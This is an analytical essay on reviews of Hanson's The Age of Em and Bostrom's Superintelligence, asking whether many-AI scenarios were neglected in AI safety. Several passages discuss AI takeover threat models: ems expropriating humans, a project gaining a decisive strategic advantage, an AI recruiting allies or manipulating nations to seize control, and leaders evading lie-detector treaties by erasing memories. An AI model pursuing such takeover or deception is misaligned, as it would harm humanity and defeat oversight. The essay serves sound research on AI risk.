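Caplan, a fellow economist, chose 23 quotations from randomly selected pages on economics, organization and sociology, and judged Hanson about 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson sets aside four as misreadings or beside the point. Caplan disputed 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those 12 disputes depended on ems being robot-like, and if they are not counted as errors, the figure falls to 31%. Much of the book therefore held up when a critic checked it, at least if one accepts Hanson's view of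 how people work.

By then the argument had moved to slavery. Hanson held that slaves have been a minority in most societies and aren't known for good work. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan answers that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. He says Stalin's nuclear scientists weren't free to quit, and that fear helped them build a bomb quickly. He adds that threats usually fail because owners don't know how much a slave can produce, but the owners of ems would know this fairly accurately from the performance of other copies of the same em.

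Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and posted a summary. Another blogger, Bradley Hansen, replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of the summary's statements were wrong, and that he had no idea what "Em" was. People were arguing seriously about the book's content, but some of the argument no longer required knowing that the book was about artificial minds.

### Can an economy double every month?

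Caplan called the prediction that the economy would double every month the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson gave several reasons for it. Factories take one to three months to produce machinery worth as much as their own. A 3D printer can make half its own parts in three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, it could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Hanson also noted that farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, and that another jump of the same size would make the economy double in between a week and a month.

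Caplan's best reply is that obstacles multiply as growth speeds up. Zoning, regulation, scarce resources and any task that still needs a human would each slow growth, and removing one would expose the next. He put the chance that the economy would double every month, even if ems arrived, at no more than one in a million, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree. Hanson answered that similar obstacles must have delayed the earlier jumps in growth, and people got past them. One in a million seems much too confident for an economy that nobody has observed, but a self-reproducing printer is also weak evidence about mines, power stations and ports.

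Hanson illustrated how strong the incentive to remove the obstacles would be by saying that rapid growth might let one city or nation dominate the world. An economy that doubles monthly grows 4,096-fold in a year, so a city that started a year before its rivals could end up with nearly everything. That is close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and it would arise within Hanson's competitive scenario. Caplan's rejoinder quotes Hanson's remark but doesn't discuss it.

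Other reviewers questioned the book's prediction of very low wages. The economist Peter St Onge didn't believe wages would fall as low as the tiny cost of running an em. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, wondered whether copying oneself might become taboo. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson replies that taboos against having children didn't keep the value of labour from being very low during most of pre-industrial history.

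### What happens to the humans

Hanson hopes that ems will leave rich human retirees alone, because both rely on the same laws and financial system. Baum thought this far too optimistic. He argued that ems much smarter than humans and eager for profit could trick, threaten or tempt people out of their wealth, and that humans would probably die out or scrape by. He noted that Hanson proposes subsidies to make the em era arrive sooner, and called this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

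In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that less intelligent people have usually kept their wealth, and that retirees control fortunes despite being weaker than the people around them. This is true, but retirees live at the same speed as their heirs, and everyone expects to retire. Neither would be true of humans living among ems. Hanson adds that humans should probably worry more about what follows the short em era.

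Caplan wrote that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance in a single calendar year is around 40%, because ems experience millennia in that time. His figure requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical em speed, a year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years each, so the chance is 18% (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) over one year and 33% over two. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but any steady risk that looks negligible to each generation of ems builds up very quickly for humans.

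Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and no guarantee. Caplan pressed him on whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why. When Hanson summarized the dispute in *Caplan Debate Status*, he listed growth, docility and slavery as Caplan's three main points and did not include the extermination of humanity.

Caplan is partly responsible for this. He expected docile ems that would pose no serious threat, so he offered the 40% as a consequence of Hanson's assumptions, not as his own forecast. He still kept the argument in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: A Succinct Assessment*, and added that the danger would grow as ems developed a separate identity, vastly outnumbered humans and got no work from them in return. This is an argument about AI risk in a world of many minds, made by an economist outside AI safety.

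Some critics disliked the em world even assuming that humans survived it. Alexander accepts that his values are provincial and arbitrary but wants to defend them anyway. He doesn't think full employment and plentiful food are enough to make a society good. Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed Hanson for Singularity Weblog, called it the "best worst book" he had read in a long while and described its world as an efficiency utopia. Hanson answers that most people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to see value in ems who live for their work, though he doesn't promise that nothing of value would be lost.

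### Economics, curiosity or AI risk?

| Reviewer | Background | Main dispute with Hanson | Read mainly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | AI safety | Order of arrival; whether ems stay human | Futurism and economics, with AI risk in a follow-up |
| Sandberg | AI safety | Too little defence of emulation | Economics that bears on existential risk |
| McCluskey | AI safety | How slowly other AI arrives | Economics that leaves out a risk |
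| Baum | Catastrophic risk | Whether humans survive | Social science, with a warning |
| Caplan | Economics | Docility, slavery, growth | Economics |
| Bailey | Journalism | Whether copies accept deletion | Curiosity |
| Poole | Journalism | Attitudes to scanning; the outcome | Curiosity, and a horrifying one |

Other outsiders mostly used the book for their own purposes. The economist Tyler Cowen valued it as an indirect commentary on the present. Zoe Williams, also in *The Guardian*, used it to ask how to distribute resources in a world without work. Brian Clegg recommended it to science fiction authors as a source of plots.

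All four reviewers with an interest in AI safety or catastrophic risk mentioned some danger, which suggests that such readers didn't find the book irrelevant. But they mostly left the danger undeveloped. McCluskey observes that Hanson's analysis makes superintelligent software look unlikely, but that Hanson doesn't say what to do about "modest probabilities of huge risks". His review ends just after he says it would be valuable to consider how to improve on the em scenario.

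Sandberg went further, arguing that labour that firms can copy would transform the economy whether it came from ems or other AI, and that the result might destroy whatever gives humanity its value. He connected this to Bostrom's earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He also said that nobody yet had good tools for analysing such scenarios, though it would be "remiss not to try". His review therefore supports the explanation that people set the subject aside because it was hard to work on.

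A comment under Alexander's review comes closest to a safety analysis. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, called Hanson's scenario very incomplete because someone would build superintelligent AI when the em era ended. He argued that the outcome would depend on who built it and how hard they worked on safety. Fast-thinking ems would make safety work easier, but they would also be racing one another, and some might have strange or unethical values, so he thought the prospects looked gloomy.

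*Ascended Economy*, Alexander's follow-up to his review, is the best test of the two readings. In it he imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. An automated fund then buys its shares, and other automated companies become its customers. Each change is profitable, but together they produce an economy that could grow without serving anyone. But because humans make the first investments, he expects firms to ultimately serve human demand unless something goes wrong by accident.

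Alexander argues that companies already look for loopholes in the laws that restrain them, and that a superintelligent company would nearly always find one. Regulating it would therefore require solving "Friendly AI", the problem of building an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. He adds that this world might be better for alignment research than Bostrom's, because people would see the problem coming and many systems would approach superintelligence at about the same time. But he doubts that humans could handle the transition once unregulated companies were the smartest things around.

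Alexander says he doesn't expect this scenario to happen, because he thinks superintelligence will "explode while still in the lab", before an economy can form around it. This is reasoned rejection, since he took the scenario seriously and gave a reason for setting it aside. It is also partly absorption, because he turned a problem about an economy into a problem about the goals of each company.

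Alexander's reason does repeat the single-AI picture, as a defender of the neglect charge could point out. But he states it as a premise that others can dispute, and Hanson had already disputed it. The question that mattered most for AI safety was whether one AI would suddenly rise above the rest. *The Age of Em* compares that scenario to a "super-villain comic book plot". Alexander was a little offended, and replied that it was no weirder than civilization passing from humans to ems within a year or two.

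The reviews therefore suggest that the book's framing left it at the edge of the AI risk literature, rather than keeping people from reading it. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety work, even partly funded Baum's review. But Baum hoped that more scholars, especially social scientists, would follow Hanson's lead.

The contrast with Bostrom's control chapters proves little, because a different author wrote them for a different purpose. Those chapters are about machines whose goals somebody has to choose, whereas an em starts with the motives of the person it was copied from. Hanson's book also has no comparable call to action, and the subsidies he suggests would speed up the transition that Baum feared.

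### After language models

Hanson later became much more confident in the book. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he puts the chance that the book will be a useful guide at 80% and offers to bet on it at even odds. He says the book put the chance at 5%, though the first reviewers quoted 10%. He thinks the scenario would still be relevant if ems collected only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. His proposed bet starts when ems become as cheap as the median human worker, so nobody can settle it yet.

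The copyable workers that have arrived are language models, which companies train largely on text without scanning anyone's brain. Alexander's view of which technology would come first now looks much better than Hanson's. Ozyrus made this point on LessWrong in *Welcome to the decade of Em* (2023), saying that Hanson had not anticipated transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, or the early software agents built on them. The post's only comment asked whether Hanson's era wasn't supposed to last only about two years.

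Few people seem to have gone back to score the book since then, but its central economic idea has returned. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people think too much about how smart each AI will be and overlook what AIs gain by being digital, such as that firms will be able to copy and merge them. He expects companies staffed entirely by AIs to work very differently from human ones, though he is only 25% sure of his description. A January 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog, linked to the essay and raised the question of whether Garett Jones, another economist at George Mason, had influenced Patel.

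Replacing ems with language models affects some parts of Hanson's forecast more than others. His argument about wages needs only workers that firms can copy cheaply, as Sandberg saw in 2016. The chapters on em courtship, religion and attitudes to death need human minds, and so does part of his hope for human retirees, which rests on ems keeping "direct social ties to ordinary humans". An em might still have a sister or old friends whose property it would want to respect, but a language model has no human family.

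## Were there argued reasons to give many-AI scenarios less attention?

Writers gave several reasons to pay less attention to many-AI scenarios, and most were in print by early 2015. One AI project might pull so far ahead that no multipolar period happened. A multipolar world might turn into a singleton anyway. AI might arrive before brain emulation, in which case Hanson's em economy would never exist. Researchers might also have to solve the control problem however many AIs there were, and they might lack methods for studying the questions that arise only with many AIs.

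People who argued for these claims and answered objections rejected many-AI scenarios by argument, while people who took the claims for granted came closer to sidelining those scenarios, even if the claims were true.

### How one project could pull ahead

Bostrom's case for a single winner starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low near human level, partly because an AI could quickly absorb the contents of the internet. He expects optimization power to surge after the crossover, the point when the system contributes most of its own improvement. If optimization power then rises in proportion to intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays at a constant *R*, intelligence grows exponentially,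 at a rate of *I*/*R*.

In Bostrom's example, two projects are six months apart, and each needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. The nine months don't affect the result, because the leader finishes before its rival reaches the crossover whenever its lead is longer than the final stretch. Bostrom's six historical races had gaps of roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Five of those leads would have been long enough with a final stretch of three months, but only three with a stretch of a year.

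Bostrom also considers whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its monopoly to an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom thinks an AI might hesitate less. People dislike gambling everything, they are unsure what a coup would bring, and conspirators have to worry about one another. A unified AI would have no fellow conspirators and might not share the other inhibitions.

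This is a real argument, but it relies heavily on the words "need not". An AI that was cautious or easily satisfied might leave its rivals alone, so this step depends partly on the AI being the kind of maximizer that critics say the field took for granted.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson challenged the takeoff premise in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a July 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden growth in power. Hanson accepts that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task, but he doubts there will be a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world.

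Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, and a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To out-innovate everyone else, a project would need much better versions of a great many modules, which Hanson thinks is far more innovation than projects the size of those that built nuclear weapons and rockets could produce. He adds that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

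The rest of the world is also trying to improve its software. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, outsiders also benefit from a project's advances unless it keeps them secret, in which case it earns no revenue from them. Hanson compares Bostrom's picture to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging one and waving it in the town square.

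In a guest contribution to the LessWrong reading group's post on chapter 5 (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Even that jump would leave the team with only about an eighth of world output, which was then about $80 trillion a year. To match the whole world within a year, the team would have to double its output about sixteen times, or roughly once every three weeks.

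A reader replied that the project would not need half the world economy, because it could seize something smaller, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than others produced. Christiano answered that this requires the AI to be better at theft than everyone else, and that governments would more likely confiscate a dominant firm's assets. He did allow that if the world suddenly discovered that AI research capacity was what mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up holding 90%.

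Another reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men. Others pointed out that disease and local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo added to the thread that an AI could also recruit allies, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions.

### Who had the better of it?

The most serious reply to Hanson disputes his argument about modules. A commenter at Overcoming Bias argued that intelligence may have a simple core, a general way of learning that applies to many subjects. Improving that core would improve every module at once. The commenter guessed that fewer than ten copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and plausibly just one, could match the intellectual output of the rest of the world's AI researchers.

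Hanson also complained that Bostrom gives no argument for a local explosion and assumes that readers already find it likely enough to study. This is too harsh, since Bostrom argues for low recalcitrance at some length in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*. But he says much more there about how a system might improve itself than about why its rivals would fall behind. Grace noticed the same gap in *Superintelligence 6*, the post on chapter 4. She agreed that people would put more effort into a promising project, but thought this fell far short of showing that the project could rival the world in producing what it needed to improve. A week later she pointed out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from outside it, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast.

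This dispute was public. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about it on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and their exchanges became a free e-book of more than 490 pages. At Econlib in 2013, Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralized way. Brundage wrote in *Futures* that Bostrom "hardly settles the issue", and quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that machine intelligence may run into a wall of growing complexity. Grace's posts for MIRI linked to Hanson's criticism and included Christiano's. She also remarked that few people believe a single project will dictate the future.

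On the other hand, Hanson read a few dozen online reviews of Bostrom's book and found that only two, both on Goodreads, mentioned his main objection. Most of the longer reviews also passed over chapter 11 and didn't question whether there would be one winner, even though specialists were arguing about that premise.

Later developments partly support each side. Language models acquire many skills from one general method of training, which is closer to the simple core than to thousands of separately built modules. But several companies know the method, as Hanson would have expected. As of December 2026, the leading companies are closely matched, and Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes many of the world's biggest companies as racing to build superintelligence. This is strong evidence against a small, obscure project surprising everyone.

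A close race now counts much less against a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on how the leader's margin compares with the length of the final stretch after the crossover. If two companies are two months apart, the follower is still in contention when the stretch takes a year, but has probably lost when it takes a month. We can't infer the length of that stretch from how close the race is now. Some people have also made the claim about countries instead of companies. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and warns about China getting it.

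### A singleton in the end

The singleton hypothesis, which has a topic page on the EA Forum, is the view that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Someone who accepts it might think that researchers should concentrate on the final singleton's goals even if Hanson is right that many AIs will arrive together, because the multipolar period would be temporary.

Bostrom relies on a long historical trend towards larger political units and on the three routes in chapter 11: a further breakthrough, organizations of loyal digital workers, and a treaty. After a breakthrough, digital minds would have less to fear from using a decisive advantage, because even if retaliation killed nine-tenths of their population, backups could replace the dead at once. A state could also hold on to power more easily by staffing its police with copies of one carefully checked, loyal mind.

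Reliable lie detectors would help rivals trust each other, but they would not guarantee the treaty, because a leader could order subordinates to cheat, erase the memory of giving the order, and then pass the test. Bostrom suggests that states might commit in advance to regular testing, but a state could evade that commitment with the same trick if it acted early enough.

Members of the reading group also argued about permanence. One pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* that no species has achieved a decisive advantage over all other life, and that stopping every small AI from surviving somewhere would be very hard. Another replied that a singleton can tolerate other minds as long as it caps their power, and that no other arrangement looks as stable over billions of years.

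The second reader may well be right about billions of years. If a singleton has a 1% chance of forming in any century, and never breaks up once it forms, the chance that one exists after 10,000 years is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and it keeps rising towards 100%. But there would still be a 50% chance of a multipolar world after about 6,900 years, so even if a singleton eventually forms, the multipolar period before it could last longer than recorded history. To show that this period would be short, Bostrom needs his further claim that digital minds would speed everything up, and even a short period could include a war or the expropriation of every human.

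A later singleton doesn't cancel those risks. In chapter 14, Bostrom considers a world that gets emulations first and other AI second. He adds the risk of the first transition to the risk of the second, given that humanity survives the first. By the same method, if the multipolar period carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the formation of a singleton then carries a 20% risk, the total is 28% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). The multipolar period also affects the later risk, because whoever is powerful at the end of it will probably write the treaty or build the enforcer.

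Bostrom gives one good reason for leaving the problem until later: the parties creating a singleton after the transition might be superintelligent, and therefore much better than we are at solving the control problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has the best answer to this argument for delay. Some dangers arrive before anyone has a trustworthy superintelligence to consult, and some remedies work only if people adopt them before then. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win.

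So permanence was an argued reason to give many-AI scenarios less attention, but it is a weak reason to skip chapter 11. It more strongly supports reading the last third of the chapter along with the first two thirds.

### AI before emulations

Peter McCluskey's *Book review* of *Superintelligence*, from July 2014, set aside the multipolar chapter, which he describes as being about worlds dominated by brain emulations. He argues that better-designed AI would eventually replace the emulations, so such a world "isn't really an alternative" to the scenarios in the rest of the book. This short blog post is the clearest case of a reviewer giving a reason for passing over the chapter, since none of the six longer reviews gave one.

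The reason rests on a misdescription of chapter 11, nearly all of which still applies if AI comes before emulations. The mistake is understandable, because Bostrom credits the economic model to Hanson and often writes about emulations, but the model assumes only cheap digital minds. Bostrom says that "emulations or AIs" could double their numbers in minutes, and that his point about loyal organizations applies to many kinds of machine intelligence.

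*The Age of Em* has lost more of its relevance because language models arrived before any emulated human brain. The table separates the parts of Hanson's analysis that require a human mind from the parts that require only a worker firms can copy.

| Hanson's claim | What it depends on | If AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls close to the cost of running a worker | Cheap copying and competition | Survives |
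| Copies of a few originals do most of the work | Originals that are costly to produce and cheap to copy | Survives, with trained models as the originals |
| Most workers exist for one short job | Cheap copying and deletion | Survives, without needing a human mind to accept it |
| Running cost is proportional to speed | How emulations use hardware | Needs a new estimate |
| Workers keep human habits, loyalties and religion | A scanned human brain | Mostly goes |

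The last row matters most for safety. If the workers' motives aren't scanned from humans, Hanson's economy has the control problem again, but it still has many competing workers.

On Hanson's premises, a multipolar world is more likely if AI arrives before ems. In his post on foom, he allows that emulation might plausibly bring a sudden gain, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful, but he expects software to improve bit by bit in many places. A reader who accepted his economics but expected AI first should therefore have become more interested in a world of many AIs. Hanson drew much the same conclusion and accepted funding from Open Philanthropy to study AI as ordinary software, although the funder warned that it might come to see that scenario, too, as foreseeably unlikely.

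### The same work either way

McCluskey also gave the most practical reason for working on a single AI. He thought that designing an AI to have the values we want was almost as desirable in a world of many AIs as in one with a single winner. Paul, a commenter on the review, agreed, saying that a singleton was not very likely but that most of Bostrom's problems remained without one. Brundage similarly said that the book would be useful even if no dominant AI arose. People could therefore reject the single-AI forecast and still work on the control problem.

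Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* supports the reasons for giving many-AI scenarios less attention. Human investors could earn as much as machines if they had AIs that managed their money faithfully, and rivals could trust an enforcer whose goals they had jointly designed. Bostrom closes by warning that multipolarity may bury the control problem "under a new set of problems".

However, ten AIs could each do exactly what their owners wanted while the owners fought a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists dangers of this kind, including new weapons and a takeover by whichever people control superintelligence. Solving the control problem would not deal with either, and might make such a takeover easier.

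The work of controlling AI also differs somewhat between one-AI and many-AI worlds. Bostrom notes that an AI can be restrained by the threat of punishment from other powerful agents only if those agents exist. Several question-answering AIs could also check one another's answers. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* adds that a sudden takeover calls for a very different approach from a gradual rise in ability. In a 2007 talk transcribed by a member of the reading group, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that the most sensible solution was a large "ecology" of AIs and people under a common constitution, with AIs watching AIs. He said that the thinking on this was just beginning and needed economists, psychologists and sociologists, few of whom were working on AI safety.

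McCluskey also saw this gap. He got the impression that Bostrom doubted anyone could do much about the risks from many AIs, and found this strange. He wanted writers on the subject to consider how several AIs would treat weaker minds, and how humans could bargain for "a habitable niche". He also couldn't tell how far the control chapters depended on a single winner. The view that little could be done about these risks was one that readers attributed to Bostrom more than one he defended. He does not say in chapter 11 that the multipolar risks are hopeless, and if anything, he thinks the tools of economics and game theory make such worlds easier to analyse.

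Bostrom makes a related argument about influence in chapter 5, where he advises activists to plan mainly for scenarios in which governments and other large players are slow to notice AI, even if those scenarios are less likely, because a few individuals can do more in them. Similar reasoning could favor work on single-winner scenarios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single winner has a 20% chance and a multipolar world has the other 80%, and that a research program would improve humanity's prospects by 5 percentage points in the first case and 1 point in the second. The expected gains are 1 point and 0.8 points, so the effort should go to the less likely scenario. If the multipolar gain were 1.5 points, the effort should go to the multipolar scenario instead. Grace replied to Bostrom's advice in *Superintelligence 7* that activists could also try to change whether large players pay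 attention.

By 2026 governments and very large companies are paying attention, so the scenarios Bostrom recommended focusing on mostly no longer apply. Companies also run large teams of AI models, which complicates the idea that researchers can make one system safe and then copy it. Developers can test one copy of a model and still not know how a thousand copies will behave when they divide up a job, or when they work for customers whose interests conflict. Grace had noted in the same post that a very capable AI might not act as a single strategic unit, because different people would control different copies of it.

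## Have later papers and discussions built on the two books?

Researchers now write quite a lot about worlds with many AIs, and they often use Bostrom's word "multipolar" to describe them. But they seem to take few of their arguments from chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* or from *The Age of Em*. The evidence for this is patchy, consisting of citation counts for a few related papers and a close look at a handful of texts.

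Citation counts don't show whether later work built on the multipolar parts of the two books, because they don't record which chapters were cited. *Nick Bostrom*, a profile on the rankings website Academic Influence, lists 611 citations for *Superintelligence*, and PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 308. If citations were proportional to chapter length, about 61 of the 611 would be for chapter 11 and 177 for the four control chapters. But the total would be the same whether all of the citations or none of them were for chapter 11.

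### Papers that match the chapters

Bostrom also wrote separate papers on several of the book's subjects, and databases count the citations to each one. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, so it corresponds to chapter 7, which gives the reasons for worrying about control. *Thinking Inside the Box*, which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, discusses how to control an AI that only answers questions, and is closer to the chapters on control.

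The paper that best matches chapter 11, *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom 2004), predates the book. It describes how unchecked evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent organization while eliminating every form of being that we care about. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a global policy that changes which life forms succeed. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a seven-page note, is relevant mainly because it defines "singleton", the thing a multipolar world lacks.

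*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. The paper works out the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of caution. More teams, more hostility between them and, surprisingly, better information about one another can each make a disaster more likely. The model has many actors, but it is closer to the races in chapter 14 than to the competing superintelligences in chapter 11.

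| Paper | Nearest part of *Superintelligence* | Academic Influence citations | Per year to 2022 | PhilArchive citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the precipice* (2016) | Chapter 14, races | 103 | 17.2 | No count |
| *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) | Chapter 7, what machines want | 140 | 14.0 | 45 |
| *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) | Chapters 9 and 10, control | 105 | 10.5 | 18 |
| *The future of human evolution* (2004) | Chapter 11 | 66 | 3.7 | 18 |
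| *What is a Singleton?* (journal version, 2006) | Chapters 5 and 11 | 47 | 2.9 | 14 |

Academic Influence doesn't date its counts, but the newest works by Bostrom on its list are from 2022, so the table averages over the years up to then. The site also mistakenly lists *The Superintelligent Will* twice, with 13 more citations under the second entry, and wrongly dates the evolution paper to 2001.

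On these figures, the evolution paper is cited about a quarter as often per year as *The Superintelligent Will*, and the note on singletons about a fifth as often. PhilArchive's counts are much smaller, but their yearly averages up to 2025 give the same proportions.

Age explains part of the gap. Few people worked on the subject in 2004, so for years hardly anyone was around to cite the evolution paper. But even if all 66 of its citations had come after 2012, it would have averaged 6.6 a year, less than half the rate of *The Superintelligent Will*. The place of publication probably mattered too, since *The Superintelligent Will* came out in the journal *Minds and Machines* and the evolution paper was a chapter in a collection called *Death and Anti-Death*. Also, almost anyone who writes about dangerous AI has to explain why a machine would do harm, and *The Superintelligent Will* is the standard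 reference for that. Far fewer authors need a reference on evolution among digital minds.

People cite *Racing to the precipice* at least as often per year as the papers about a single AI, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the field had no interest in many actors. Reviewers of *Superintelligence* showed the same interest in rivalry among AI's builders when they discussed chapter 14 and skipped chapter 11. The racing model assumes the first AI will be very powerful and transformative, so the model ends before a multipolar world could begin.

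PhilArchive also lists the 14 works that cite *What is a Singleton?*. Five are by Bostrom, one of them with Armstrong and Sandberg. The other nine cover topics from nanotechnology to surveillance by mind-reading machines, and at least three are about government, including a proposal for a global peace treaty to reduce the risk of war involving a superintelligence. Multi-agent systems come up in only one of the nine summaries, for a paper by Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy on the identity of AIs, a counterpart to the problem of what makes someone the same person over time.

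One work on that list comes close to saying that the multipolar parts were neglected. In 2019, Alexey Turchin divided proposals for AI safety into local ones, which align or confine a particular AI, and global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. He found that most proposals were local and didn't explain how to prevent someone else from building a dangerous AI. This is a fair criticism of considering only one AI, but Turchin treats the other AIs as something to prevent, while Chapter 11 is mostly about how they would live.

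### A research agenda that set superintelligence aside

Critch and Krueger (2020) went much further in planning for many AIs. Their technical agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examines 29 lines of research that might help humanity survive advanced AI. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and David Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, so a whole society of machines would count as a single system.

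They give two reasons for looking beyond a single AI that serves a single person. Once somebody works out how one person can delegate a task to one AI, others will copy the method many times, and there will soon be many AIs doing similar things. Many different groups will also want a say in governing any AI powerful enough to threaten everyone, so a safety method that answers to only one of them is unlikely to satisfy the rest. Critch and Krueger sort their research directions accordingly:

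- one person or group and one AI: 12 directions
- one person or group and several AIs: 8 directions
- several people or groups and one AI: 5 directions
- several people or groups and several AIs: 4 directions

Twelve of the 29 directions therefore involve several AIs, the same number as involve the simplest pairing. Critch and Krueger warn that the combined behaviour of many systems could cause a catastrophe, with no single AI responsible. Their list of hazardous social conditions includes the economic displacement of humans, which is also the subject of Bostrom's "Of horses and men".

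With that much overlap, chapter 11 would have been a natural source. But they introduce *Superintelligence* to explain why their report "explicitly avoids dependence" on Bostrom's central concept. They think an AI could threaten human survival without being better than people at practically everything. They also object that his arguments for why a superintelligence would be unstoppable, such as the instrumental convergence thesis, seem to require an AI that behaves roughly like a rational agent.

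They use the term *prepotence* instead of superintelligence. An AI technology is prepotent if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. A system might do this by being better at science than all human experts together, by manipulating nations into ceding their resources, or just by copying itself too fast. They compare the last case to a virus that kills a much larger and more intelligent organism by multiplying faster than its immune system can respond.

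Bostrom's and Hanson's arguments about wages and population also depend on fast copying, though Critch and Krueger explain the danger through biology instead of economics. The part of *Superintelligence* they dispute is chapter 7. Like the critics who reviewed the book in 2014 and 2015, they treat it as an argument about one machine, even though they have moved away from that picture themselves.

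They don't blame the picture for the shortage of earlier work. In 2020 they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, whether from one AI or many. They suggest several reasons, including that computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do, that journalists relied so heavily on science fiction that some academics stayed away, and that existential safety involves so many present and future people that a single researcher would find it hard to pursue. If they were right, the gap was wider than the charge of neglect implies, and a preference for single-AI stories would explain only part of it.

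### When can the leader disable everyone else?

Philosophers who argue that many AIs would be safer than one have also drawn on what Bostrom says about how a single project could win. They take up the gaps between rivals in past technology races and ask when a leader could disable everyone else. In their simplest model, an attack takes time *A* to prepare, a defence takes time *D*, and the rival starts later by a lag *L*. The leader wins outright if

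*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose that an attack takes four months to prepare and a defence takes two. If the rival is three months behind, the leader strikes a month before the defence is ready, but if the rival is only one month behind, the defence is ready first and both AIs survive. Bostrom made a great deal depend on the length of the takeoff, but it makes no difference in this model because both AIs have to go through one. The model leaves out bargaining, which might let the two AIs avoid a fight.

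The same philosophers think humanity should prefer the outcome with several survivors. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single AI that takes over has a 10% chance of sharing them. If many AIs survive, about 10% of them will share our values, and they could join coalitions that protect us. This argument assumes that whether one AI shares our values is independent of whether the others do. If developers all use similar methods, the AIs may be all friendly or all hostile, and having more of them would help us very little.

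Bostrom mentions the same hope at the start of chapter 11. The philosophers' version is more exact because it specifies which quantities would have to change. But it is about who survives a conflict, and doesn't require a view on how wages or population growth would affect the survivors.

### What forum writers took from the books

LessWrong's topic page on multipolar scenarios, which mentions Bostrom's book in its definition, lists 27 posts, the latest from September 2025. By far the most popular is Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, from March 2021, with 287 points and 65 comments. (An agent-agnostic process continues regardless of which agents take part.) The median post has 20 points, and Grace's post on the first part of chapter 11 has 9. Forum readers were evidently willing to upvote a post about many AIs, though five of the 27 posts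 drew no comments.

Several of these posts take up problems from the end of chapter 11. In the same month of 2020, Jesse Clifton asked how developers would train their systems to interact with other labs' systems, and Anni Leskelä wrote about commitment and credibility among AIs, which Bostrom had discussed as an obstacle to a treaty. Six of the 27 titles include the word "multipolar". But political scientists used that word for a world of several great powers long before Bostrom did, and bargaining theory also predates his book, so a shared subject isn't much evidence that these writers got it from him.

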